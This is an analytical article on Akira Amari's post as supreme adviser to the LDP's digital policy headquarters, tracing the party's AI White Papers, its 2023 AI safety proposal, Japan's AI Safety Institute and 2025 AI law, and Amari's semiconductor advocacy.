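# Akira Amari's role in the LDP Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society

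## The post Amari held, according to the party's officer lists

Akira Amari is a Japanese politician and former economy minister who in 2023 and 2024 was supreme adviser (最高顧問) to the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (デジタル社会推進本部), a policy body of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In those years, one of its project teams wrote the LDP's proposals on generative AI for the government of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The headquarters' officer list of 16 February 2023 names Amari as supreme adviser, Takuya Hirai as head (本部長), and Masaaki Taira as the first of three deputies to the head (本部長代理).

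The LDP (自由民主党) printed that list in *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), part of "Digital Nippon", its yearly series of digital policy proposals. The list has 67 names. Amari's comes first, and nobody else holds his rank. Fifteen ordinary advisers (顧問) follow, and then Hirai. Fourteen of the seats further down go to the chairs of the party's policy divisions, from defence to fisheries. Because the list is so long, being on it is weak evidence that someone worked on digital policy, though the top place does show Amari's seniority.

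That seniority came from a long career. A native of Atsugi in Kanagawa prefecture, Amari studied political science at Keio University, worked at Sony for two years and then became secretary to his father, Tadashi Amari, a member of parliament. He won a seat in the House of Representatives in December 1983 and served there until October 2024. He was labour minister in 1998–99 and minister of economy, trade and industry from 2006 to 2008. In 2012 he chaired the party's Policy Research Council, the body to which the digital headquarters belongs. That December Shinzo Abe appointed him to the new cabinet post of minister for economic revitalisation. He resigned in January 2016 amid bribery allegations. From 2019 he chaired the party's tax commission. Kishida chose him as LDP secretary-general, the party's second-highest post, in the autumn of 2021. He resigned about five weeks later because he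 had lost his constituency in that year's general election, though he kept a seat through proportional representation.

### From the e-Japan committee to the headquarters

According to taroyamada.jp, the website of the LDP lawmaker Taro Yamada, the headquarters grew out of a special committee on "e-Japan" that the party started in 2001, the year Japan's basic law on information technology took effect. A special committee on IT strategy (IT戦略特命委員会) followed. That committee, also under the Policy Research Council, issued 自由民主党's *デジタル・ニッポン２０１７* (2017) on 23 May 2017. In 2019 the party had a Special Committee for the Promotion of Digital Society, and from September 2020 it had the headquarters in its present form.

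Yoshihide Suga also became prime minister in September 2020, with a plan to create a government Digital Agency. Yamada, who became deputy to the new headquarters' secretary-general, lists 27 meetings between 19 October and 18 December, most of them held by subcommittees on local government systems, data use, cybersecurity and the My Number identity card. One was a joint session with a party policy division to review the government's draft plans, so proposals went from the government to the party as well as from the party to the government.

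The Digital Nippon series began in 2010, while the LDP (自由民主党) was in opposition, and the party treats the volumes as one continuous project despite the changes of committee. It credits the special committee's June 2020 volume with proposing the Digital Agency. Parliament passed the necessary laws in May 2021, and the agency opened that September. The party has an interest in claiming this credit, but the order of events is consistent with its account. The headquarters then produced *デジタル・ニッポン 2022* (自由民主党, 2022) in April 2022, under Kishida, with his slogan of a "new capitalism" in the subtitle.

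Later, in the 2022–23 cycle, Hirai's headquarters set up five small project teams, for disaster response, AI, web3 (internet services built on blockchains), digital skills and digital security. The party called this a first attempt at working this way.

### How an LDP proposal reaches the prime minister

In outline, a project team drafts a proposal, the headquarters takes it up, the Policy Research Council examines and approves it as the party's position, and senior members take it to the prime minister or a cabinet minister. Parts of this process appear in records of individual cases.

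The disaster-response team left the clearest account of the first stage. It met eleven times between 26 October 2022 and 15 March 2023. At the early meetings, officials from several ministries, and later companies and academics, explained what disaster data they held and how they shared it. The team discussed an outline on 8 March. A week later, its members approved the draft and left the final text to their chair, Ryosei Akazawa. The finished proposal is dated 28 March.

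The headquarters held eleven hearings of its own between 15 February and 28 April 2023, mostly on government systems and data. It then summarized each team's proposal in Digital Nippon 2023 and attached the full texts as annexes, including the AI team's White Paper. The volume, dated 16 May, has the names of both the Policy Research Council and the headquarters on its cover.

There are two earlier examples of the last stage. On 17 November 2020 the headquarters settled its first proposals for the Digital Agency and planned to hand them over the next day, according to Jiji Press' *保険証とマイナンバーカード統合を 自民、デジタル庁に若手登用も提言* (2020). They called for a permanent body with strong powers directly under the cabinet, and for young people from inside and outside government in its senior posts. They were to go to Hirai, then the minister in charge of digital reform, who by 2023 was head of the headquarters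 himself. On 25 May 2021 the headquarters presented its Digital Nippon volume to Prime Minister Suga, as taroyamada.jp (2022) records, after one subcommittee alone had held twelve hearings with firms such as Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, NTT and Fujitsu.

These cases are better evidence of how the route starts and ends than of what happens in between. Jiji Press reported no separate decision by the Policy Research Council between the meeting of 17 November and the planned handover, and it is unclear how closely the council reviewed the text.

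### The AI project team

The body that wrote the party's AI proposals was the headquarters' Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (AIの進化と実装に関するプロジェクトチーム). Its officer list bears the date 25 January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has fourteen names:

- Kisaburo Tokai, adviser (顧問)
- Masaaki Taira, chair (座長)
- Kenichiro Ueno, deputy to the chair
- Takao Ochi, Yoshihiro Seki and Toshiharu Furukawa, vice-chairs
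- Keitaro Ohno, chief secretary (幹事長)
- Akihisa Shiozaki, secretary-general (事務局長)
- six deputy secretaries-general, among them Hideto Kawasaki and Ken Akamatsu

Two of these titles are easy to confuse in English. Shiozaki was the officer in charge of the team's secretariat. Ohno's title, 幹事長, is the same one Amari held in the party as a whole in 2021, which English-language newspapers also translate as "secretary-general".

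Neither Amari nor Hirai, who headed the parent body, is on the AI team's list. Taira chaired the team and Shiozaki was its secretary-general, and they held the same posts in the web3 team.

Amari was not on the team. Thirteen of its fourteen members, all but Ueno, also appear on the headquarters' list of three weeks later, so the team was in effect a working group of the headquarters' own officers. Most came from the headquarters' middle and lower ranks: vice-heads served as the team's vice-chairs, and deputy secretaries-general held the same post in the team. Senior rank did not rule out membership, since Tokai was an adviser to both bodies, and the team therefore had a senior figure from the headquarters as its formal adviser without Amari.

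Amari and Hirai are not listed on any of that cycle's five project teams, including the AI team. The most likely explanation is that, as supreme adviser and head, they oversaw the whole headquarters and left the teams to others. Their absence from the AI team therefore does not show that either man lacked interest in AI, but it does mean that Amari had no listed post in the group that drafted the AI proposals.

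### The list of 2024

自由民主党's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), which the headquarters issued on 21 May 2024, includes a later, undated officer list. Amari is still supreme adviser and Hirai is still head, but several other posts have new holders.

| Post in the headquarters | 16 February 2023 | May 2024 volume |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme adviser (最高顧問) | Akira Amari | Akira Amari |
| Advisers (顧問) | 15 members | 14 members |
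| Head (本部長) | Takuya Hirai | Takuya Hirai |
| Deputies to the head (本部長代理) | Masaaki Taira, Ichiro Miyashita, Ryosei Akazawa | Masaaki Taira, Masanobu Ogura |
| Vice-heads (副本部長) | 11 members | 11 members |
| Chief secretary (幹事長) | Karen Makishima | Karen Makishima |
| Secretary-general (事務局長) | Fumiaki Kobayashi | Masaki Ogushi |

Kobayashi had moved to 事務総長, a post just above Ogushi's that the earlier list lacks. Among the ordinary advisers, Yoshitaka Shindo, Hiroshige Seko and Eriko Yamatani had left, and Shigeyuki Goto and Satsuki Katayama had joined.

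The AI team had shrunk from fourteen members to eleven. Taira was still chair and Tokai still adviser, but Takuo Komori had replaced Shiozaki as secretary-general. Again, neither Amari nor Hirai was a member, and neither belonged to any of the five other teams the headquarters had by then, including a new one on digital services for children and parents.

### What a supreme adviser does

The lists give Amari's rank but not his duties. His title literally means "highest adviser", and its place above the head on the lists shows precedence, not necessarily authority. The fifteen ordinary advisers also come before Hirai on the 2023 list, but that does not mean all fifteen outranked him in running the body.

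The same volumes show a little of the work done in several of the other posts, but none of the supreme adviser's. Hirai signed the foreword of the 2024 volume as head of the headquarters. Ogushi, as secretary-general, opened that year's round of meetings on 28 February by presenting the plan for the volume. The policy division chairs evidently held their seats because of their jobs, since the same fourteen divisions appear on both lists with fourteen different people. The disaster team's record shows that its chair had the power to settle a text.

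The records do not show whether Amari attended the headquarters' meetings. For 2023, 自由民主党 listed the ministries, companies and other guests who spoke at the headquarters' hearings. For 2024, 自由民主党 did much the same, but added two of the headquarters' own officers, Ogushi and Taira. Taira took part in a session on fraudulent advertising on social media. Amari is not among the speakers in either year, but neither is Hirai, who was head throughout. The records list only speakers and topics, with no attendance roll for lawmakers.

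A supreme adviser might read drafts and press ministers on the party's behalf, or might do little more than lend the headquarters a senior politician's name. An officer list doesn't record what Amari did, so it can't show which role he played.

### Before 2023 and after May 2024

A photograph from the agency AFLO, *Ruling LDP's tax chief Akira Amari speaks* (2020), offers some evidence of an earlier role. It shows Amari speaking about the digital transformation of government at the Japan National Press Club in Tokyo on 22 October 2020, and the caption calls him "head of LDP's new digital policy team". The timing suggests that this team was the headquarters, whose first meeting on Yamada's list had taken place three days before. Hirai was in the cabinet that autumn, receiving the party's proposals, so someone else was presumably leading the party's side.

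But the caption does not name the headquarters. "Team" could mean the whole body or a smaller group within or alongside it, and "head" is a photo agency's translation of a Japanese title that the caption does not give. The caption makes it plausible that Amari had a leading part in the party's digital work from the start of the Suga government, perhaps a more active one than he had in 2023, but an officer list from 2020 is still needed. His exact post in the headquarters between 2020 and 2022 remains unconfirmed, as does the date he became supreme adviser.

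The end of his term is also uncertain. The May 2024 volume is the later of the two documents listing him in the post. He lost his seat in parliament that October, which may have ended the appointment, but neither list includes a term of office or a rule that would settle the question. The headquarters was still active in December 2025, when it issued 自由民主党's *「公正」「公平」「迅速」な給付を実行するための給付システムの構築に向けた緊急提言* (2025), an emergency proposal for a system to pay public benefits quickly, again under the Policy Research Council.

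## The AI proposals sent to the Kishida government

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the headquarters and its AI project team produced three main proposals on AI for the Kishida government: an AI White Paper, an urgent proposal on AI safety, and a second White Paper. All three were issued in the name of a party body, with no individual lawmaker on the title page. The only known account of a delivery is for the 2023 White Paper, and that account does not mention Amari.

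| Document | Date | Signing body | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI White Paper | April 2023 | AI project team | To Prime Minister Kishida, 9 May 2023 |
| Urgent proposal on AI safety | 14 December 2023 | Headquarters | Recipient unknown |
| AI White Paper 2024 | 11 April 2024 | AI project team | Recipient unknown |

### The White Paper of April 2023

The AI team had a draft of the LDP (自民党) *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) by 30 March 2023. The team wrote that a new era of artificial intelligence had begun and that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services like ChatGPT, could set off new economic growth. The draft's cover is marked "strictly confidential" and has the subtitle "Japan's national strategy in the new era of AI".

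The final summary, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), dates from about 13 April. It has five parts:

- a new national AI strategy
- stronger capacity to develop AI within Japan
- thorough use of AI in government
- encouragement and support for the use of AI in business
- a new approach to regulating AI

To show why a new strategy was urgent, the team quoted experts it had consulted. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, expected AI to affect almost all white-collar work. Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratory, compared the change to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The team also warned of plausible falsehoods in language models' output and of more sophisticated fake information. It thought it was time to reconsider how far Japan should stand from American and European regulation.

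The team asked the government to consider legal rules in only three areas: grave human rights violations, national security, and interference in democratic processes. Most of the paper was about developing and using AI.

Taira announced on social media that the Policy Research Council had approved the AI and web3 White Papers, making both LDP policy. The party then published a notice of the hand-over on 11 May. *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (nishio, 2023), a page on a personal website, quotes the notice and Taira's post in machine translation.

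According to the notice, the two teams submitted their papers to Kishida at the prime minister's office on 9 May. Apart from Kishida, the notice names only Taira and Hirai, and it doesn't list who attended. It therefore doesn't establish whether even Hirai was there, let alone Amari. No photograph showing who attended has been found.

### The AI Strategy Council

The party had asked for a "control tower" (司令塔) for AI policy. The government's new AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel of eight outside experts chaired by Matsuo, first met on 11 May, two days after the hand-over. Kishida and several of his ministers attended, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

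The decision to create the council almost certainly came before the hand-over, because ministers could hardly have chosen and convened eight experts in two days. The party may still have influenced that decision, since the White Paper had been ready for about a month. But the 9 May meeting looks more like a formality than the moment when the government took up the idea.

Some of the party's advisers, including Matsuo and Kitano, also joined the council. Later in May its members compared generative AI to the invention of the internal combustion engine, much as Kitano had in the party's paper. Kitano may have introduced the comparison himself, so the similarity does not necessarily mean that the council borrowed from the party. He took part in the closed session of 26 May at which, according to 内閣府's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the members settled the wording of their first document.

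The AI Strategy Council's (AI戦略会議) *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）* kept the government's existing principles, including its AI Strategy 2022. The council cited rapid technological change and the goals the G7 countries had just agreed at their Hiroshima summit as reasons for a fresh look.

The G7 also contributed to what followed. On 26 May the internal affairs minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, gave the council a short history of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks that later produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. According to the Cabinet Office's record, he traced the talks to an April meeting of G7 digital ministers and did not mention the White Paper. The omission is only weak evidence against the White Paper's influence, because ministers speaking to outside experts may have had little reason to credit their own party.

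### The safety proposal of December 2023

The urgent proposal of 14 December 2023 came from the headquarters as a whole, although the AI team later described it as its own. In 自民党's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the headquarters praised the government's speed since the spring but warned that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. It pointed to Britain's AI summit in November, the new American and British AI safety institutes, an American executive order, and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries. It had four requests:

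- guidelines for AI businesses in Japan, and work towards legislation to make sure that companies followed them
- an AI safety institute spanning several ministries, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI
- enough funding, and more research on safety technology, including defences against disinformation
- full-time staff for the government's AI strategy teams, whose members were also doing other jobs in their ministries

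The party asked for guidelines after the government had started work on them. According to Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a history of Japan's AI governance, the council instructed two ministries in June 2023 to merge and update their existing guidelines. The headquarters acknowledged that this work was under way. A draft was before the council a week after the party's proposal, and the ministries published the final version on 19 April 2024.

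The AI Safety Institute (AISI) matches the party's proposal more closely. Kishida attended the council's seventh meeting on 21 December (内閣府, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). The Cabinet Office traces the institute to an instruction he gave there, one week after the party's proposal. The institute opened on 14 February 2024.

AISI's design also resembles the party's request. The headquarters wanted an institute that would study AI safety, help set standards and work with its American and British counterparts, and AISI's duties include all three. 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) lists 13 participating government bodies, including the National Security Secretariat, the police agency, the defence ministry and the national cybersecurity centre.

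But the same features could have come from the foreign institutes, which the party was also using as models. The Cabinet Office traces AISI's origin to the British summit and does not mention the party. Ichikawa likewise describes AISI as a quick response to the American and British institutes.

The party and the government were also sharing information. *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (自民党, 2024) lists hearings at which Cabinet Office officials briefed the AI team on the American executive order on 8 November 2023 and on the secure development guidelines on 29 November. Officials may have been considering an institute before the party asked for one, so it is hard to show that the idea came from the party. The proposal probably still helped, because it gave Kishida public support from his party for a specific new body just before he ordered its creation.

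The proposal does not name Amari or its intended recipient. The only possible record of a delivery is the 7 December entry in the AI team's list, which includes the words "submission of LDP proposal" (自民党提言申入れ) and gives the internal affairs ministry as the speaker. The entry is dated a week before the safety proposal and may refer to something else.

### The White Paper of April 2024

In its second White Paper, dated 11 April 2024, the AI team listed 33 sessions over the previous year and said it had consulted more than 80 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The team argued that Japan had reached a "Stage II" in which nobody could predict how AI would develop over the next year, and that it should become the "world's most AI-friendly country". The LDP defined this as the country that best understood AI and where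 AI was easiest to develop and put to use.

Many of the team's requests were for resources, including more computing power for a wide range of developers, a new scheme for supplying them with government data, support for AI start-ups, and financial help to attract private investment in data centres. The team also asked for work to begin on a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, and for a quick and affordable supply of electricity, preferably low-carbon. Another request, for support in designing AI chips, overlapped with Amari's best-known cause, public support for the semiconductor industry, but nothing in the text connects the request with him.

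The team proposed two layers of safety rules. Most businesses would assess and reduce their own risks under the government's voluntary guidelines. For models with extremely large risks, the government would create the minimum necessary legal framework, after studying foreign laws and deciding which models and duties it should cover. The team reasoned that fixed rules would fall behind the technology, while a safe environment would encourage people to use AI. It also wanted ministries to check whether existing laws needed changes in areas such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

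The team also wanted the two-month-old AISI to develop methods for testing AI systems, study how third-party audits might work, and build a network with its counterparts abroad. The team asked the government for the money and staff to support this work.

Amari's name does not appear in the paper's chapters or its list of hearings. Like the headquarters' own lists, that list does not record which lawmakers attended. The internal affairs ministry's website has a copy of the paper labelled as a reference document for a meeting, which shows that it reached officials but not who delivered it. The following month, the LDP included the paper among the project teams' proposals in Digital Nippon 2024.

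### From the party's draft to the AI law

The legal framework had begun as a draft by outside experts working with the AI team. On 16 February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor presented the team with an outline of a "basic law for promoting responsible AI". Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), compared Europe, the United States and China, and argued that all three were moving towards legal regulation of the most advanced models.

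According to Ichikawa, the outline would have required businesses working with such models to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa doubts that domestic risk was the main motive, and thinks the party wanted to keep Japan from being criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble elsewhere.

The government discussed legislation at the ninth meeting of its AI Strategy Council, on 22 May 2024. Cabinet Office officials presented a paper on how Japan might regulate AI, following their own study of foreign laws in the previous financial year. The council's members supported an approach much like the party's, with guidelines wherever possible and binding rules for high-risk AI where necessary. 内閣府's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) does not mention the party's White Paper from the month before.

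The connection is clearer in the people involved. Atsushi Okada, one of the lawyers behind the party's outline, had been on the council since its first meeting. Two others, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, joined the government's new study group on AI legislation. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists all three at the joint meeting that opened the group's work on 2 August. So people who had drafted the party's outline were advising the government when it began preparing a law, although they were a small part of a group that included industry and consumer representatives.

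The council's interim report followed in February 2025. The science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, later told the council that the government had based its bill on this report (内閣府, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). Parliament passed the bill in May 2025, under Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba.

The law created an AI strategy headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. It allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give businesses guidance, and it obliges businesses to cooperate with government policy. But Ichikawa notes that it has no new regulations or penalties. The law left out the notification and reporting duties that had been the main binding element of the party's outline.

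The party's "AI-friendly" slogan may have carried over into the government's AI bill. In its outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office gave the government's aim as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, which is close to the 2024 White Paper's definition of "AI-friendly". To justify the law, however, it cited Japan's low private investment in AI and a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation.

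### The "Big Bang" claim

The 2024 White Paper called the LDP's 2023 paper "the beginning of everything" and the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI, and reported that the government had carried out most of that paper's proposals. The safety proposal, four months earlier, had claimed only that the 2023 paper was one of the things that prompted the government to speed up its work on AI.

The stronger claim is wrong if it refers to Japanese AI policy in general. Ichikawa lists government AI strategies from March 2017, June 2019 and April 2022, and official guidelines on AI governance from January 2022. An AISI Japan presentation on the institute's origins starts the history of Japan's international work on AI even earlier, with a 2016 meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu.

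The party has a better claim to have influenced policy on generative AI. The earlier strategies contained little about controlling AI, and by Ichikawa's count only 2.5% of the sentences in the 2022 strategy concerned governance. The AI team's draft of 30 March 2023 also came before both the G7 digital ministers' meeting and the AI Strategy Council. But ChatGPT had already given governments a reason to act, and Japan was hosting the G7 that year, so it would probably have needed some policy on generative AI even without a White Paper.

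At the council's meeting in May 2024, Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the Kishida government's AI strategy team, credited the outside experts instead, telling them that each was a parent of the AI strategy. He was thanking them for a year's work and asking them to promote it, so his remark is no more neutral than the party's claim. The party and the experts had both contributed, and some of the experts had advised both the party and the government.

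The evidence for the party's influence is strongest on legislation. Ichikawa also dates the turn towards binding law to early 2024, when the ruling party began considering it. But the records link this work to the AI team and its outside lawyers, and show no particular contribution by Amari.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The AI team's successor, the headquarters' AI and web3 subcommittee, issued an urgent proposal on 19 December 2025, more than a year after Amari lost his seat. In it the Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to expand AISI from 30 staff to 60 as a first step, allow higher pay than civil servants receive, and consider hosting an AI summit soon. The party also wanted the world's leading developers to commission AISI to test their models before release. This time the government acknowledged the party's work: Cabinet Office slides quote the proposal beside an instruction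 from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain. In May 2026 the subcommittee issued the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which deals with AI agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In it the party urged Japan to keep control over essential parts of the AI supply chain, prepare for job losses, and combine regulation with technical safeguards and public education. The party also described the 2025 AI law as the framework it had proposed, without mentioning the binding duties that the law left out. The paper was part of Digital Nippon 2026, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. The headquarters presented that package to the digital minister on 21 May, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party*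 (2026).

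## What the press reported and what Amari said himself

In 2023 and 2024, English-language news outlets wrote about Amari mainly as the politician behind Japan's public spending on semiconductors. He chaired the LDP lawmakers' group for promoting semiconductor strategy (半導体戦略推進議員連盟), or chip group, which he and colleagues had launched in 2021. No known news report from those two years links him by name to the digital headquarters, its AI project team or generative AI, though an adviser's work inside a party can easily go unreported.

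### The "chip czar"

Bloomberg interviewed Amari and Yoshihiro Seki, the chip group's secretary-general, on the same day, and called Amari a "chip czar" in the headline of its August 2023 story. The Japan Times (2023) carried the story on 3 August, and Nenni posted the full text on an industry forum as *Chip Czar Sees Japan Funding One-Third of Second TSMC Plant*. "Chip czar" was only a nickname, as Amari was not in the government. In the story itself, Bloomberg described him more exactly as chairman of the party's group on semiconductors.

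The story was about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC was building a factory in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and considering a second. The government was paying about half the cost of the first. Amari said that subsidies for such projects normally covered about one third, and that support for the first factory had been unusually large. But he did not think Japan could stay out of chipmaking. He told Bloomberg that the country had to decide whether to receive chips or provide them, and that it had "no choice but to take on this challenge, regardless of the outcome".

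Amari and Seki also wanted at least ¥1 trillion (about $7 billion) for chips in that year's extra budget. The final chip-related total was nearly twice that, at ¥1.9867 trillion, according to economy ministry slides dated May 2024, although this included money left over in an existing fund. The result does not prove that the chip group set the amount, because Prime Minister Kishida had already said in 2022 that he intended to invest about ¥10 trillion in semiconductors over a decade.

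Amari did seem well informed about the government's plans. In November 2023 he spoke of a subsidy of up to ¥900 billion for the second factory, according to *Japanese Gov’t Grants TSMC 900B Yen, Kumamoto Fab 2 Announcement Soon* (2023) by the market research firm TrendForce, which described him as leader of the "parliamentary association to promote semiconductor strategy". Seki had given the same figure two weeks earlier, according to TrendForce's *Japanese Lawmaker Confirms Additional ¥900 Billion Subsidies for TSMC’s Kumamoto 2nd Fab* (2023), which mistook him for the secretary-general of the whole LDP. In February 2024 the economy minister, Ken Saito, announced ¥732 billion. DIGITIMES reported that this and the subsidy for the first factory together covered about 40% of TSMC's investment in both factories.

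The chip industry also knew Amari for his work on economic security, the protection of supplies and technologies that a country cannot do without. SEMICON Japan's *注目の基調講演「SuperTHEATER」* listed one speaker on the trade fair's opening panel on 13 December 2023 as head of the LDP's economic security headquarters and chair of the chip group. The speaker was almost certainly Amari, who chaired the chip group. The organisers did not list his post in the digital headquarters, but they had little reason to at a semiconductor event.

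### Defeat and successor

Amari lost his seat in the general election of 27 October 2024. Sayuri Otsuka of the Constitutional Democratic Party, who had campaigned for more childcare and nursing care, beat him in Kanagawa's 20th district. Two days later The Japan Times called him an LDP "heavyweight" and "one of the chip sector's biggest advocates", and noted growing concern about how much public money the industry was receiving.

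On 19 November the party named Daishiro Yamagiwa as the chip group's new chairman. Like Amari, Yamagiwa was a former minister for economic revitalisation who had resigned over a scandal, in his case alleged ties to the Unification Church. Bloomberg's *Japan’s LDP Names Former Minister Yamagiwa as Chip Czar* shows that the nickname applied to whoever held the job. Bloomberg wrote there that Amari had "championed Tokyo's renewed push for chips", but did not mention his post as supreme adviser.

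Amari seems to have kept an honorary role. When The Japan Times reprinted a September 2024 interview with him, it changed his title from chairperson of the chip group to honorary chairperson. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that President William Lai of Taiwan awarded him an economic affairs medal in 2025 for his work on industrial ties between Taiwan and Japan.

### Who spoke about AI

Akihisa Shiozaki, secretary-general of the party's AI team, described the party's AI proposals and the Hiroshima AI Process in a talk at a technology conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023. CNET Japan covered the talk in a report that nishio quotes in machine translation. Shiozaki also discussed a "Japanese ChatGPT" and said that Japan would no longer build the battleship Yamato, a giant Second World War warship that now stands for grand and outdated projects. He apparently meant that Japan should not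 put all its resources into one huge national model.

The "guy" in Bloomberg's 2023 article *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI* was Taro Kono, the digital minister, who was outside the AI team.

Shiozaki and Kono both held posts whose duties included explaining AI policy, but Amari did not. The difference in their press coverage is therefore better evidence of who spoke for the policy than of who shaped it.

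### Amari's own statements

Amari's fullest known statement touching on AI is an interview that The Japan Times published on 25 September 2024 in a special supplement on Kyushu's chip industry. The supplement was not news reporting, and the interviewer mostly let Amari make his case. The interview was later reprinted, also in a special supplement. AI comes up twice in the September version, both times in the writer's sentences rather than in quotes from Amari. In one, the writer notes that AI, like self-driving cars and quantum computing, relies on microchips. The writer may have been paraphrasing Amari, but Amari did not discuss the benefits of AI in any detail.

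Amari talked mostly about dependence. He said that chips had once been parts for vacuum cleaners and televisions, but now whole societies ran on them, and that a country that only received chips would leave others in control of its digital infrastructure. He said that more than 90% of high-end logic chips, the kind that process data, were shipped through the Taiwan Strait, and asked what a naval blockade there would do to the world.

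Amari wanted a supply network among countries that trusted one another, rather than for Japan to make everything itself. Japan would contribute materials and manufacturing equipment as well as chips. He also thought Japan needed older types of chip, because he expected China to respond to American export controls by trying to dominate that market.

His main worry about computing was electricity. He said data centres were using so much of it that many countries faced chronic shortages. He wanted far smaller and faster chips, and had hopes for optical semiconductors, which use light. He considered the Japanese telecoms company NTT the leader in that field. The AI team had approached much the same problem from the supply side.

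Amari's clearest warning about technology concerned political control. He said that biometric systems could recognise every face in a country within seconds, and that a society under electronic control had an "exceptionally high affinity" with dictatorship. Face recognition commonly uses AI, but Amari did not describe it as AI, and the newspaper's reprint omitted his sentence about faces. His concern resembles the AI team's worries about human rights and democracy in 2023, but he proposed no legal rules for AI in the interview. The international standards he wanted democratic countries to set were for semiconductors.

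Nohara (2024), the director-general responsible for information policy at the economy ministry, made the case for AI much more directly in a Japan Times supplement of the same date, writing that advanced semiconductors were "especially essential" for developing and using generative AI in Japan. Amari had argued for chips since before ChatGPT's release, and his case did not depend on generative AI.

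In 2021 Amari gave an interview to the foreign policy journal *Gaiko* (外交) about economic security in a digital society. He had recently chaired a party body that produced two proposals on the subject, in December 2020 and May 2021. He defined economic statecraft as using economic means to make another country accept one's demands, and said that countries had done this throughout history. The interview's headline called for "strategic autonomy", which means not depending too heavily on other countries, and "strategic indispensability", which means supplying things they cannot do without. His later argument about receiving and providing chips applies both ideas.

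Amari was still making that argument after he left parliament. In the interview that the Taipei Times reported in March 2026, he called chips a matter of national survival and said that whoever controlled semiconductors controlled the world. He said Japan could make sensors, memory and power chips but lacked high-end logic chips. The report did not mention AI, although demand for AI was by then one of the main reasons countries wanted such chips.

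None of these statements sets out a position on how to regulate AI. If Amari gave a fuller view, it is likely to be in the regular reports he wrote on parliament.

### Chips and computing power

Amari's most plausible connection with AI policy is indirect. AI developers need many advanced chips to train and run their models, so a politician who wins money for chip factories may also be helping AI developers. How much he helps depends on which chips the factories make.

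TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto was a poor match for training advanced AI models. According to the economy ministry's slides, its products were logic chips of the 22/28 and 12/16 nanometre generations, mainly for customers in Japan. Smaller numbers mean newer technology, and the leading chips for training AI models in 2023 were several generations ahead. TSMC made most of those in Taiwan. It announced plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan only in early 2026, more than a year after Amari left parliament.

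Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that aims to mass-produce the most advanced logic chips by 2027, is a closer match. Amari seems to have known the project from near its beginning. In the 2024 interview he said that IBM had asked the government whether Japan could mass-produce its chip designs, and that existing Japanese companies had been reluctant to try. Rapidus then set out to recruit the country's best engineers. "We contacted each one of them," Amari said of a list of 100 names. By "we" he may have meant the company, its political supporters or both, but he spoke as a participant. He believed Rapidus had a chance because 2-nanometre chips were so different from older ones that only about a tenth of an engineer's experience would carry over. Seki was more openly cautious, and told Bloomberg in 2023 that Rapidus was a "tough project".

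The extra budget for the 2023 financial year included ¥575.4 billion for an economic security fund that covered computing resources (計算資源), power chips, materials, equipment and electronic components. The ministry's slides do not show how much went to each. Taiwan News, citing Nikkei, reported a government request for ¥2 trillion to support both chip production and generative AI, apparently for the same budget.

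In 2024 the AI team made requests on computing and chip design, and the one on computing also appears in the LDP's outline of the White Paper. The government had already put money for both areas into the extra budget, so the requests could have come from the ministry, AI developers or the team's own hearings, without Amari's influence.

Official figures also began to group chips and AI together. In August 2023 the economy ministry counted ¥1.76 trillion for Japan's "chip and digital strategy": ¥1.2 trillion for semiconductors, ¥500 billion for batteries and ¥60 billion for software. In November 2024 Prime Minister Ishiba pledged more than ¥10 trillion for semiconductors and AI together. A draft of his plan set aside about ¥6 trillion for next-generation chip development and the mass production of power chips, and at least ¥4 trillion for investment and loan guarantees. A year later the ministry's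 total for chips and AI since 2021 was about ¥5.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Japan’s ruling party eyes $6.5b a year for chips, AI* (2025).

Amari's part in AI policy is easy to overstate because some of the spending now counted as support for AI began as chip spending, which he had argued for on other grounds.

### Yoshihiro Seki's two posts

Seki is the clearest personal link between the chip group and the AI team. He was a vice-chair of the AI team in January 2023, and Bloomberg identified him as the chip group's secretary-general in an interview that August. He still held the chip group post in November 2024, under Yamagiwa, and in November 2025, when he was seeking about ¥1 trillion a year for chips and AI.

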